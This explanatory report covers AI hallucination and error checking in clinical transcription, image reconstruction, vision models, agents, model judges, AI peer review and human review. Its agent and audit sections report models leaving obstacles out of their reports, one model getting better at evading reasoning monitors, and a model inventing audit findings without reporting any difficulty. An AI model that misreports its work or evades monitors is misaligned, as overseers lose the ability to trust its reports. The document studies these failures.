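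Newer studies mostly test models on audio that contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript is then empty. Any text is therefore invented, and nobody has to compare wordings. The same paper cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). But Aparin, Popov and colleagues got 86.9% from the same model on their own test set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of sounds, and neither figure shows how often a clinic's transcripts contain invented text. If 2% of a recording's segments had no speech, a rate of 40% would put invented text in 0.8% of all segments.

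Other speech models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on files of noise. They wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. Some models may also learn the fault from Whisper. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on Whisper's transcripts. Such models do not necessarily pick up the whole fault, since *Calm-Whisper* (2025) mentions evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings. But anyone who uses a second speech model to catch invented text should check whether it was trained on the first model's transcripts.

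Several repairs work fairly well in tests. Aparin and colleagues shifted Whisper's internal activity away from the pattern they had found in hallucinations, which cut the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3% but made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. A simpler method is to delete phrases that the model often invents, and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* provides a list of them for this purpose. Such a filter also deletes a listed phrase when a speaker really said it, and it would miss inventions that aren't on the list, such as the egg wash.

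### How long to keep a recording

In Britain, many social workers already use AI transcription to write records about families and vulnerable adults. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, published a study of this practice covering 39 social workers and 17 local authorities. Parker (2026) writes for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute found the current approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

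The study is too small to provide an error rate, but it shows who carries the risk. According to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, social workers assumed full responsibility for what the tools wrote, though they differed considerably over how reliable the tools were. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* adds that they could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes. If a mother later denies saying something in the record and nobody kept the recording, the social worker has only their own memory to support the record.

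A useful record consists of the audio, the unedited transcript with a timestamp for each sentence, and the software version. The timestamps matter because few people will listen to an hour of audio to check one sentence, but many would listen to ten seconds.

At a minimum, the organization should keep the audio until someone who was present has approved the note and the person it describes has had a chance to read and dispute it. For a routine appointment, a few weeks might be enough. If the note will support a decision such as removing a child from a family, it makes sense to keep the audio until the time for appeal has passed. Even a long period won't cover every case, since a colleague may first rely on a note years later. Keeping a random sample for audits would at least show how often the notes contain errors.

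Recordings cost little to store. At 32 kilobits per second, which is adequate for speech, an hour of audio takes up 14.4 megabytes, so 10,000 ten-minute consultations would fit into about 24 gigabytes. Privacy is a much stronger objection than cost, because a recording contains more than the note does, including remarks about relatives and things the speaker asked to leave out. Some people will say less if they know the recording will be kept, and thieves or a hostile party in a court case may obtain it. British and European data protection law also prohibits keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the organization needs to decide on a purpose and a deletion date before it starts recording.

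One compromise is to delete the audio but keep a timeline of when a separate program detected speech. The timeline contains no words, so it reveals little, but a sentence that the transcript places in a silent stretch is suspect. The timeline can't expose a false sentence that replaces something a person really said.

### Details that a reconstruction adds or removes

A medical scanner takes measurements, and software calculates the image from them. Taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster, but then more than one image fits the data.

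Imagine an image of four pixels in two rows. The scanner measures only the total brightness of each row and each column, and all four totals are 10. Here are two images that fit:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, top row | 5 | 5 |
| Image A, bottom row | 5 | 5 |
| Image B, top row | 6 | 4 |
| Image B, bottom row | 4 | 6 |

Image A shows uniform tissue and image B has two bright spots. In general, if x is the image and M is the calculation that turns an image into measurements, the scanner records y = Mx. Any pattern z for which Mz = 0 can be added to the image without changing the measurements, because M(x + z) = Mx. In the example, z is +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row.

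A generative model chooses between such images based on the complete scans it was trained on. If nearly all those scans showed healthy tissue, it will tend to choose image A and remove real spots. If most came from patients with a disease, it may add spots that aren't there. Older software tends to leave blur or streaks where it lacks data, so a radiologist can see that part of the image is unreliable. A generative model fills the same gap with natural-looking texture because it was trained to produce images that resemble real ones.

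Checking the image therefore requires the raw measurements, but they may not be enough. A program can recalculate the row and column totals from the finished image and confirm that they match, but images A and B will both pass. Measuring the diagonal from top left to bottom right would distinguish them, because it adds up to 10 in image A and 12 in image B. With the raw data, a hospital can at least run a second reconstruction method and treat a spot that appears in only one result as doubtful. If a treatment decision depends on the spot, it is safer to scan that area again in full, preferably before the patient leaves.

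Enhancing an ordinary photograph raises the same problem. Making it four times larger in each direction replaces every original pixel with 16 new ones, and the original pixel determines at most their average. Software that sharpens a blurred license plate this way will produce clear letters whether or not the photograph contained enough information to identify the real ones.

Anyone who enhances a photograph should keep the original for as long as people might use the enhanced version, which takes little storage. Raw scanner data take up far more space than the finished image, so keeping all of them for years may be impractical. A hospital could keep them until a radiologist has reported on the scan and the doctors have chosen a treatment, and longer for disputed scans and a random sample. It should also store the name and version of the reconstruction software with the image, because otherwise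 a later reader won't know that a model supplied part of the image.

### Descriptions of images the model never received

A model that interprets images can also invent the whole image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about pictures in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, but left out the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators often use.

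In the medical part of the study, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image without supplying them: a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of skin. They asked each question 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases, taken together, were more common. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

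These rates apply only when the image is missing, and how often that happens depends on the software around the model. If one upload in 1,000 fails, a service that answers 10,000 questions about images will receive about ten questions with no image attached. At a rate of 60%, about six of those ten users would get a description of an image the model never received. A patient who had tried to upload a photograph of a mole would have no reason to suspect that the model hadn't seen it.

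A high test score and a detailed explanation are poor evidence that a model used the image it was asked about. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard image tests when they got no images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. It did this by exploiting patterns in the questions.

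An ordinary program can prevent the simplest case by blocking questions about an image when none is attached. Blank and unrelated images are harder to catch. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Detect Before You Leap* that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases. They used a separate model to score how well each image matched the question and withheld the answer if the match was poor, which reduced the rate to 7.5%. This check sorted images correctly as related, unrelated or blank 83.5% of the time, so it may also withhold some good answers.

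Training the model itself to decline has a similar pattern of success. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it eliminated the failure for blank images, but the model also sometimes refused when the image was fine. Most of the remaining failures involved images of the right kind that were not the ones in question. This is the dangerous case in a hospital, where the wrong image is likely to be another patient's chest X-ray. The picture may show no sign of the mistake, so the software has to compare the patient's identification number on the image file with the one on the request.

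The system should record which image the model received so that its answer can be checked later. If the hospital already archives its scans, the system can store a digital fingerprint instead of a second copy. This is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes, so it can show whether an archived scan is the one the model received. The record should also include any settings used to shrink or crop the image beforehand, as many systems do, because these changes can remove a small fracture from the image. This record takes up almost no space and reveals nothing about the patient's body, so there is little reason to delete it before the answer itself.

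### One false assumption in a long task

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to send appointment reminders. The current list is missing from the folder, so the agent uses an older one and assumes that little has changed. It looks up each phone number, writes each message and sends it without a mistake. It correctly reports that it has sent 400 reminders, but some patients now have the wrong date, and people who booked recently received none.

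This is a silent hallucination as *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* uses the term. The paper classifies such errors but doesn't measure them. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the agent's report against the facts would find nothing wrong, because the report doesn't include the false statement that the older list was current.

Long tasks provide many opportunities for such errors. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

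1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

To bring this below 5%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Real steps are not independent, however. In the clinic example, one wrong choice of file spoils many messages. As an extreme case, suppose a false assumption ruins all 50 steps in 1% of tasks and the other tasks contain no errors. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but only 1% of tasks fail. Finding out how often an agent fails therefore requires measuring whole tasks, because a 1% error rate per step is compatible with task failure rates of both 1% and 39%.

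Agents also recover from some of their mistakes, for example by trying something else when a program crashes or a search finds nothing. If an agent corrects 80% of its errors before they matter, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of at least one in 50 independent steps falls to about 10%. But an agent mostly recovers from errors that produce some signal, so the errors that remain are disproportionately those that produce none. The older appointment list opens normally and contains real patients, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

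Sometimes an agent receives a sign that something went wrong but leaves it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, states that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Other products built on the same models may not get this benefit, so the companies that make them should test whether their own instructions have the same effect.

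*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes point by point through the summary of the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models. The summary describes the obstacles that the agent left out of its report as "known". If they were known, the information existed while the agent was working, and a record of its actions could have supplied it.

### What to keep from an agent's work

The record should come from the software that carries out the agent's commands, not from the agent's own account. The reasoning that models often write out as they work can be useful to read, but it is not a dependable record. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

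For each step, the log should contain the command, the time, the result with any error message, and a fingerprint of each file that the agent read or changed. If a file may later change or disappear, the system also has to keep a copy. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

With such a log, a simple program can list every failed command and check whether the final report mentions it. In the clinic example, it would find a failed attempt to open the current appointment list. Flagging every unreported failure would cause false alarms, because agents often look for a file in several places before finding it, and a report that mentioned each attempt would be unreadable. It makes more sense to flag only the files that the agent never found. The program would miss the error if the agent had never looked for the current list, because the log would show only that the agent opened the older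 one. A person would have to know that this was the wrong file.

The log has to last longer than errors usually take to surface. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes an agent system in which some failures went unnoticed for up to 60 days. A log deleted after 30 days would have lost the beginning of the longest failures. Keeping it for three months would have covered all of them. Logs of agents that change medical or financial records need to be kept longer, because someone may have to find out years later why an entry changed.

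Logs of this kind grow quickly and can contain passwords, private messages and whole documents. The system should remove passwords before storing the logs and let only a few people read the rest. It can also delete bulky parts, such as copies of web pages, earlier than the list of commands and errors.

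## Checking finished text with a second model

An organization that keeps the transcript or documents behind a text can check the text against them. People are too slow and expensive to do this for every output, so many companies use a second model, called a judge. Judges are fairly good at finding statements that the source does not support, but most are close to useless at finding what a text leaves out.

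### How a judge works and how to score it

A typical judge model receives the source, the text and an instruction, for example to check that the transcript supports every statement in a clinical note. The judge answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10, and the software flags any note that fails or scores below a threshold. Developers can also ask the judge the same question several times and combine the answers.

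One way to test a judge is to make two copies of each text, identical except for an error in one of them, and measure how often the flawed copy gets the lower score. Ties count as half, so a judge that scored at random, or gave every text the same score, would get 0.5. Another way is to submit one text at a time and measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Only the second test resembles real use, because a hospital checking a note has no corrected copy to compare it with.

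A judge can rank every pair correctly and still be of little use. Suppose it gives the correct note for one consultation a 9 and the flawed copy an 8, and gives those for another consultation a 7 and a 6. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but any threshold that flags the flawed note with an 8 will also flag the correct note with a 7.

### Omissions in clinical notes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues used both kinds of test in the companion paper to their audit of AI scribes. They corrected a set of notes against the transcripts and made 500 pairs, each consisting of a corrected note and a copy with a single error introduced. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact, and in 202 it contained added or altered content. Omissions were hard to create because clinical notes often state the same fact twice. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models, so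 in some pairs the researchers deliberately left part of the fact, or a second mention of it, in the copy.

The researchers built eight judges from one GPT model by varying three things: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for important omissions, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on pairs with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on pairs with omissions. The worst did no better than chance on omissions, even with the complete note available for comparison.

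None of the eight was usable on single notes. The one that did best on pairs with omissions caught 8.3% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another caught 42% but wrongly flagged 32%.

This is probably because an omission leaves no sentence for the judge to look up in the transcript. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap outside medicine, where models reviewing answer keys detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones, or about three times as often after adjusting for false alarms.

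In an independent study, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could identify incomplete chatbot answers to patients' questions. The judges had a 49% to 66% chance of ranking a complete answer above an incomplete one, depending on the model, instructions and questions. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judge would have saved them almost no work.

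When a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn a pregnant woman about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia. Correcting the answer according to the judge's comments would not have added the clinician's warning. The strongest judge in the study was GPT-5 Mini, so a leading model might do better.

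### Remedies that failed

In the tests by Fox and colleagues, telling the judge to look for omissions raised the detection rate, but it also raised the false alarm rate from a range of 1.5% to 9% to a range of 6% to 32%. Asking for a score instead of a verdict lowered both rates. Asking eight times instead of once helped slightly on pairs but did not produce a usable check.

They also tried rewording a judge that their company, Composo, uses in production. Its instructions contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". After they deleted the line, detection fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an explicit request to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. This was the only rewording that improved detection without a measured increase in false alarms, but one false warning for every eight complete notes is still a lot for a check that misses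 three-quarters of the omissions.

Next, they had software rewrite the instructions automatically, keeping a new version if it did better on a set of test notes. One version improved the score on pairs by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on notes from other consultations. The selection set covered only 20 consultations, so the improvement was probably luck. Anyone who tunes a judge this way needs to keep some notes aside for a final test.

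Giving the judge more room to reason helped. One simple design's score on pairs with omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Scores for added and altered content also rose, so the gap between those errors and omissions did not close.

The choice of model matters too. A Gemini model given the same instructions as one of the eight judges caught about 20% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of the complete notes. Its reasoning could not be turned off, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

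### Checking fact by fact

What worked better was to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many specific ones. The more elaborate of two methods has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without access to the note.
2. Further model calls remove unsupported and duplicate items and grade the rest by severity, which leaves about 38 facts.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
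4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

On one set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes that contained a low share of the facts caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. The share changes little when a fact is missing. If there are 38 facts, losing one lowers it by less than 3 points. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, so no threshold separates them well.

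The other method uses a single prompt, produced by the automatic rewriting, that tells the model to list the facts in the transcript, check each one, and then score the note. It did badly when the model had no room to reason. When the model had that room, and any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs was flagged, it caught more omissions than the four-step method.

| Method | Pairs, added or altered content | Pairs, omissions | Omissions caught on single notes | False alarms |
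|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, verdict, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact by fact, four steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact by fact, one prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At these rates, the four-step method would give about 25 correct warnings and 24 false ones, and the single prompt about 37 correct and 56 false. The four-step method costs about 45 cents per note, compared with 5 cents for the single prompt, but it names the missing fact, so a doctor can check within seconds whether the note records, say, an allergy to clindamycin. The single prompt returns only a score, so the doctor has to reread the whole note.

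The four-step method is poor at finding invented content, because an invention doesn't remove any fact from the list, so it needs to be used with an ordinary judge. Both methods do better on critical omissions, catching 40% and 59% of them, but they still miss many dangerous omissions.

Neither method works when a fact missing from one section of the note appears in another, such as when the examination section omits a finding that the doctor's conclusions refer to. The four-step method caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught four, about as many as false alarms alone would produce. These omissions lose less information, though a reader may still miss the fact.

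Fox and colleagues built the test notes using a process similar to the four-step method, which could favor that method. They respond that a cruder fact-by-fact check with different prompts did about as well on pairs. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the physician agreed with the four-step method every time. However, the physician was a co-author, and ten notes is a small sample.

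The rates changed greatly on notes written by commercial scribes. The four-step method caught 52% of the notes with a verified omission but also flagged 22% of those that the earlier audit had cleared. The single prompt caught 85% and flagged 44%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions, since the audit used a strict standard and probably missed some. With a new threshold for these notes, the single prompt caught 32% and wrongly flagged 5%. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes, and reset it if it changed scribes.

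### When the judge has an incomplete list

A list of facts helps a judge only if the list is reasonably complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which newer documents often replace. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force on a given date. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents and, in some conditions, an entry from a record of replacements.

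With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as current. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 errors from the texts alone, but with the faulty record it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

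Changing the entry to say, truthfully, that no replacement was recorded did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching, though some false alarms also returned. It may be safer to have an ordinary program look up each citation in the record and have the judge compare the texts without seeing the record. A law firm with an incomplete database of overruled cases could do the same.

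### Errors planted in scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers have a harder task than judges of clinical notes, because they have no transcript to compare the paper with. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text, after an earlier set of errors proved too easy for the models. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

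The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted the preregistration information from one paper, along with a statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about them.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Some probably were, since the original papers presumably had faults of their own. The 11 systems listed in the results made about 3,600 comments in total, or 360 per paper, so an editor who wanted to find all 93 errors they caught would have to read many comments, even after removing duplicates.

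*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a checker that uses GPT-5 twice, first to find errors in AI papers and then to discard doubtful findings. The researchers reviewed 316 of its findings in published papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. Most of its warnings are therefore worth reading, but a paper without warnings may still contain errors.

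### Subtle errors and missing evidence

The benchmark *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) tested the expectation that judges miss mostly subtle errors. It used 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a small difference between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. A subtle citation error might slightly change a value from the cited paper, while a blatant one reversed the paper's conclusion.

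The table gives average detection rates for the nine or ten systems that found a meaningful number of errors.

| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
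| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones in every row, but often only modestly. Detection dipped for clear errors in the general category because the "subtle" errors there were typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot, while the "clear" ones included references to evidence that did not exist.

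Whether the systems catch an error seems to depend more on where the evidence is than on how subtle the error is. In astrophysics, they caught subtle errors in numbers more than twice as often as blatant errors in citations. Levels of subtlety are not strictly comparable between error types, but the difference makes sense. A reviewer can find two conflicting numbers by reading the paper, but may need the cited paper to see that a citation reverses that paper's conclusion.

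Skepthical, a checking system, is required to download cited papers and compare them with the claims they are cited for. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system in the main comparison caught more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did, according to its logs. Developers who want a check to happen should therefore make it compulsory. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered much of the literature. Zubeldia and colleagues both built Skepthical and ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

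The share of errors caught also depended heavily on the model and the instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37%. A company that buys a "model-based check" can't tell from that description which of these rates to expect.

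For most systems, fewer than 10% of comments on copies without planted errors were clearly wrong. This rate counts comments rather than papers, so it can't be compared with the false alarm rates for clinical notes. Comments on mathematics were wrong much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

### An audit that invented its findings

A judge can also hallucinate. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.0 Pro searched academic papers for planted errors. Each paper contained a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". The model found 3 of 6 errors when it received one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and only 4 of 144 (2.8%) in the large-batch test of 48 papers.

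The model did not report any difficulty with the large test. It returned tables of findings in the requested format, with page numbers and explanations, but many of the errors listed did not exist. These invented errors included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which resemble the planted absurdities but appear in none of the papers.

In the large test, the model may have failed to open the papers and written its findings anyway, much as other models described images they had never received. The researchers had supplied web addresses instead of the text. The test consisted of six batches of eight papers, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven, so one more paper seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model failed to open the papers or was overloaded. They also ran each test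 only once, with the free version of one model.

Whatever the cause, a simple program could have caught the invented findings. Each finding claimed that a particular phrase appeared in a particular paper, so the program could search the paper for the phrase and reject the finding if it wasn't there. This check would not find the 140 errors that the model missed. To detect that kind of failure, an organization could add a document with several obvious errors to every batch and discard the results if the model finds none of them. It should also give the model the text rather than a link.

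### Shared blind spots

Adding a second judge helps less if it misses the same errors as the first, as in the earlier example of software and clinicians. Suppose each judge catches 70 of 100 errors. If their misses are independent, 9 errors get past both, but that number rises to 21 if the second judge catches only 30% of the errors the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap. If the checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

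share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

A correlation (ρ) of 0 means that the checkers' misses are independent. In the example, each checker misses 30% of the errors, so the formula gives 9% + 21% × ρ for the share of errors that both miss. If 21 of 100 errors remain, the correlation is about 0.57.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. For two checkers that each catch 70% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the errors both miss from about 17 to about 14 in 100. Raising both detection rates to 80%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to about 10. In the study's data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims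 within families and 8.9% across them, and with another kind of probe the share was slightly higher across families. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore does not replace the need for a more accurate one.

Large panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine votes with this correlation carry as much information as

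9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

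Litvak's results look more encouraging, because the other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that GPT-5.5 missed. But Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, whereas Kohli's panel needed a majority. Accepting every judge's warnings catches more errors but also means accepting all their false alarms.

Checkers that work differently may overlap less in the errors they catch. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, the correlation between Skepthical's catches and those of Claude Code with detailed instructions was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers, though there were only 45 errors of each of these types. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions tended to be wrong in the same places.

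To measure how much a second checker adds, an organization could plant 100 errors, run the first checker, and give the second only the texts that passed. If the first misses 30 errors and the second catches 9 of those, the second checker's estimated detection rate for errors the first missed is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%. A reasonably precise estimate would require several hundred planted errors, including many omissions.

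## Having a person review the output

Errors that automatic checks miss usually reach a person, such as the clinician who signs a note or the lawyer who signs a brief. That person is often the last check before someone relies on the text. In an experiment with planted errors, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

### What catching an error requires

To catch a plausible error, a reviewer has to doubt a sentence that reads like all the others, then check it against a recording, the patient's record or their own memory. A reviewer who only asks whether the text makes sense does neither. When the error is an omission, the text has no sentence for the reviewer to doubt.

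Fluent text gives a reviewer no hint of where the errors might be. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that fluent, confident language also makes people more willing to accept a machine's advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

Thorough checking is slow. The clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged about 29 sentences. At ten seconds per sentence, checking a note would take almost five minutes, and a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need more than an hour and a half.

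Most of that review time would be spent on notes without serious errors. Suppose 2% of notes contain a serious error and a clinician signs 20 notes a day. On about two days in three, even a perfect reviewer would find no serious errors. After a few weeks, skimming the notes starts to seem reasonable.

These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

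### Reviewing drafted replies to patients

Some health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors review such drafts. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors.

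On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. A hospital that judged reviews by the share of drafts edited would therefore overestimate how careful they were.

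Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Most judge models, however, hardly detect omissions. Human review may therefore help most where automatic checks are weakest, although four faulty drafts are too few for a precise comparison.

In a survey, 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Reviewers' confidence in a tool is evidently a poor sign that they are catching its errors. The detection rate could be higher or lower in real clinics than in this simulation. Doctors who know a patient may notice a wrong detail more easily, but they have other work waiting and no researcher examining their edits.

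### How wrong advice changes decisions

An older experiment with mammograms shows that expertise does not prevent automation bias. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a simulated AI that they believed was a new product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

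The experiment compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions, so part of the drop reflects the help that the right ones gave. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not of how often this happens in practice.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so doctors don't seem to defer to AI more than to people.

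An AI's omissions can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The group was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is consistent with readers treating the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The same could happen when a doctor reads a tidy AI summary that omits a finding.

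Two newer studies tested language models. In the first, a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got its normal suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The group shown the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

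NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot. The result therefore includes people who never saw the wrong advice and probably understates its effect on those who did. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much correct advice helped.

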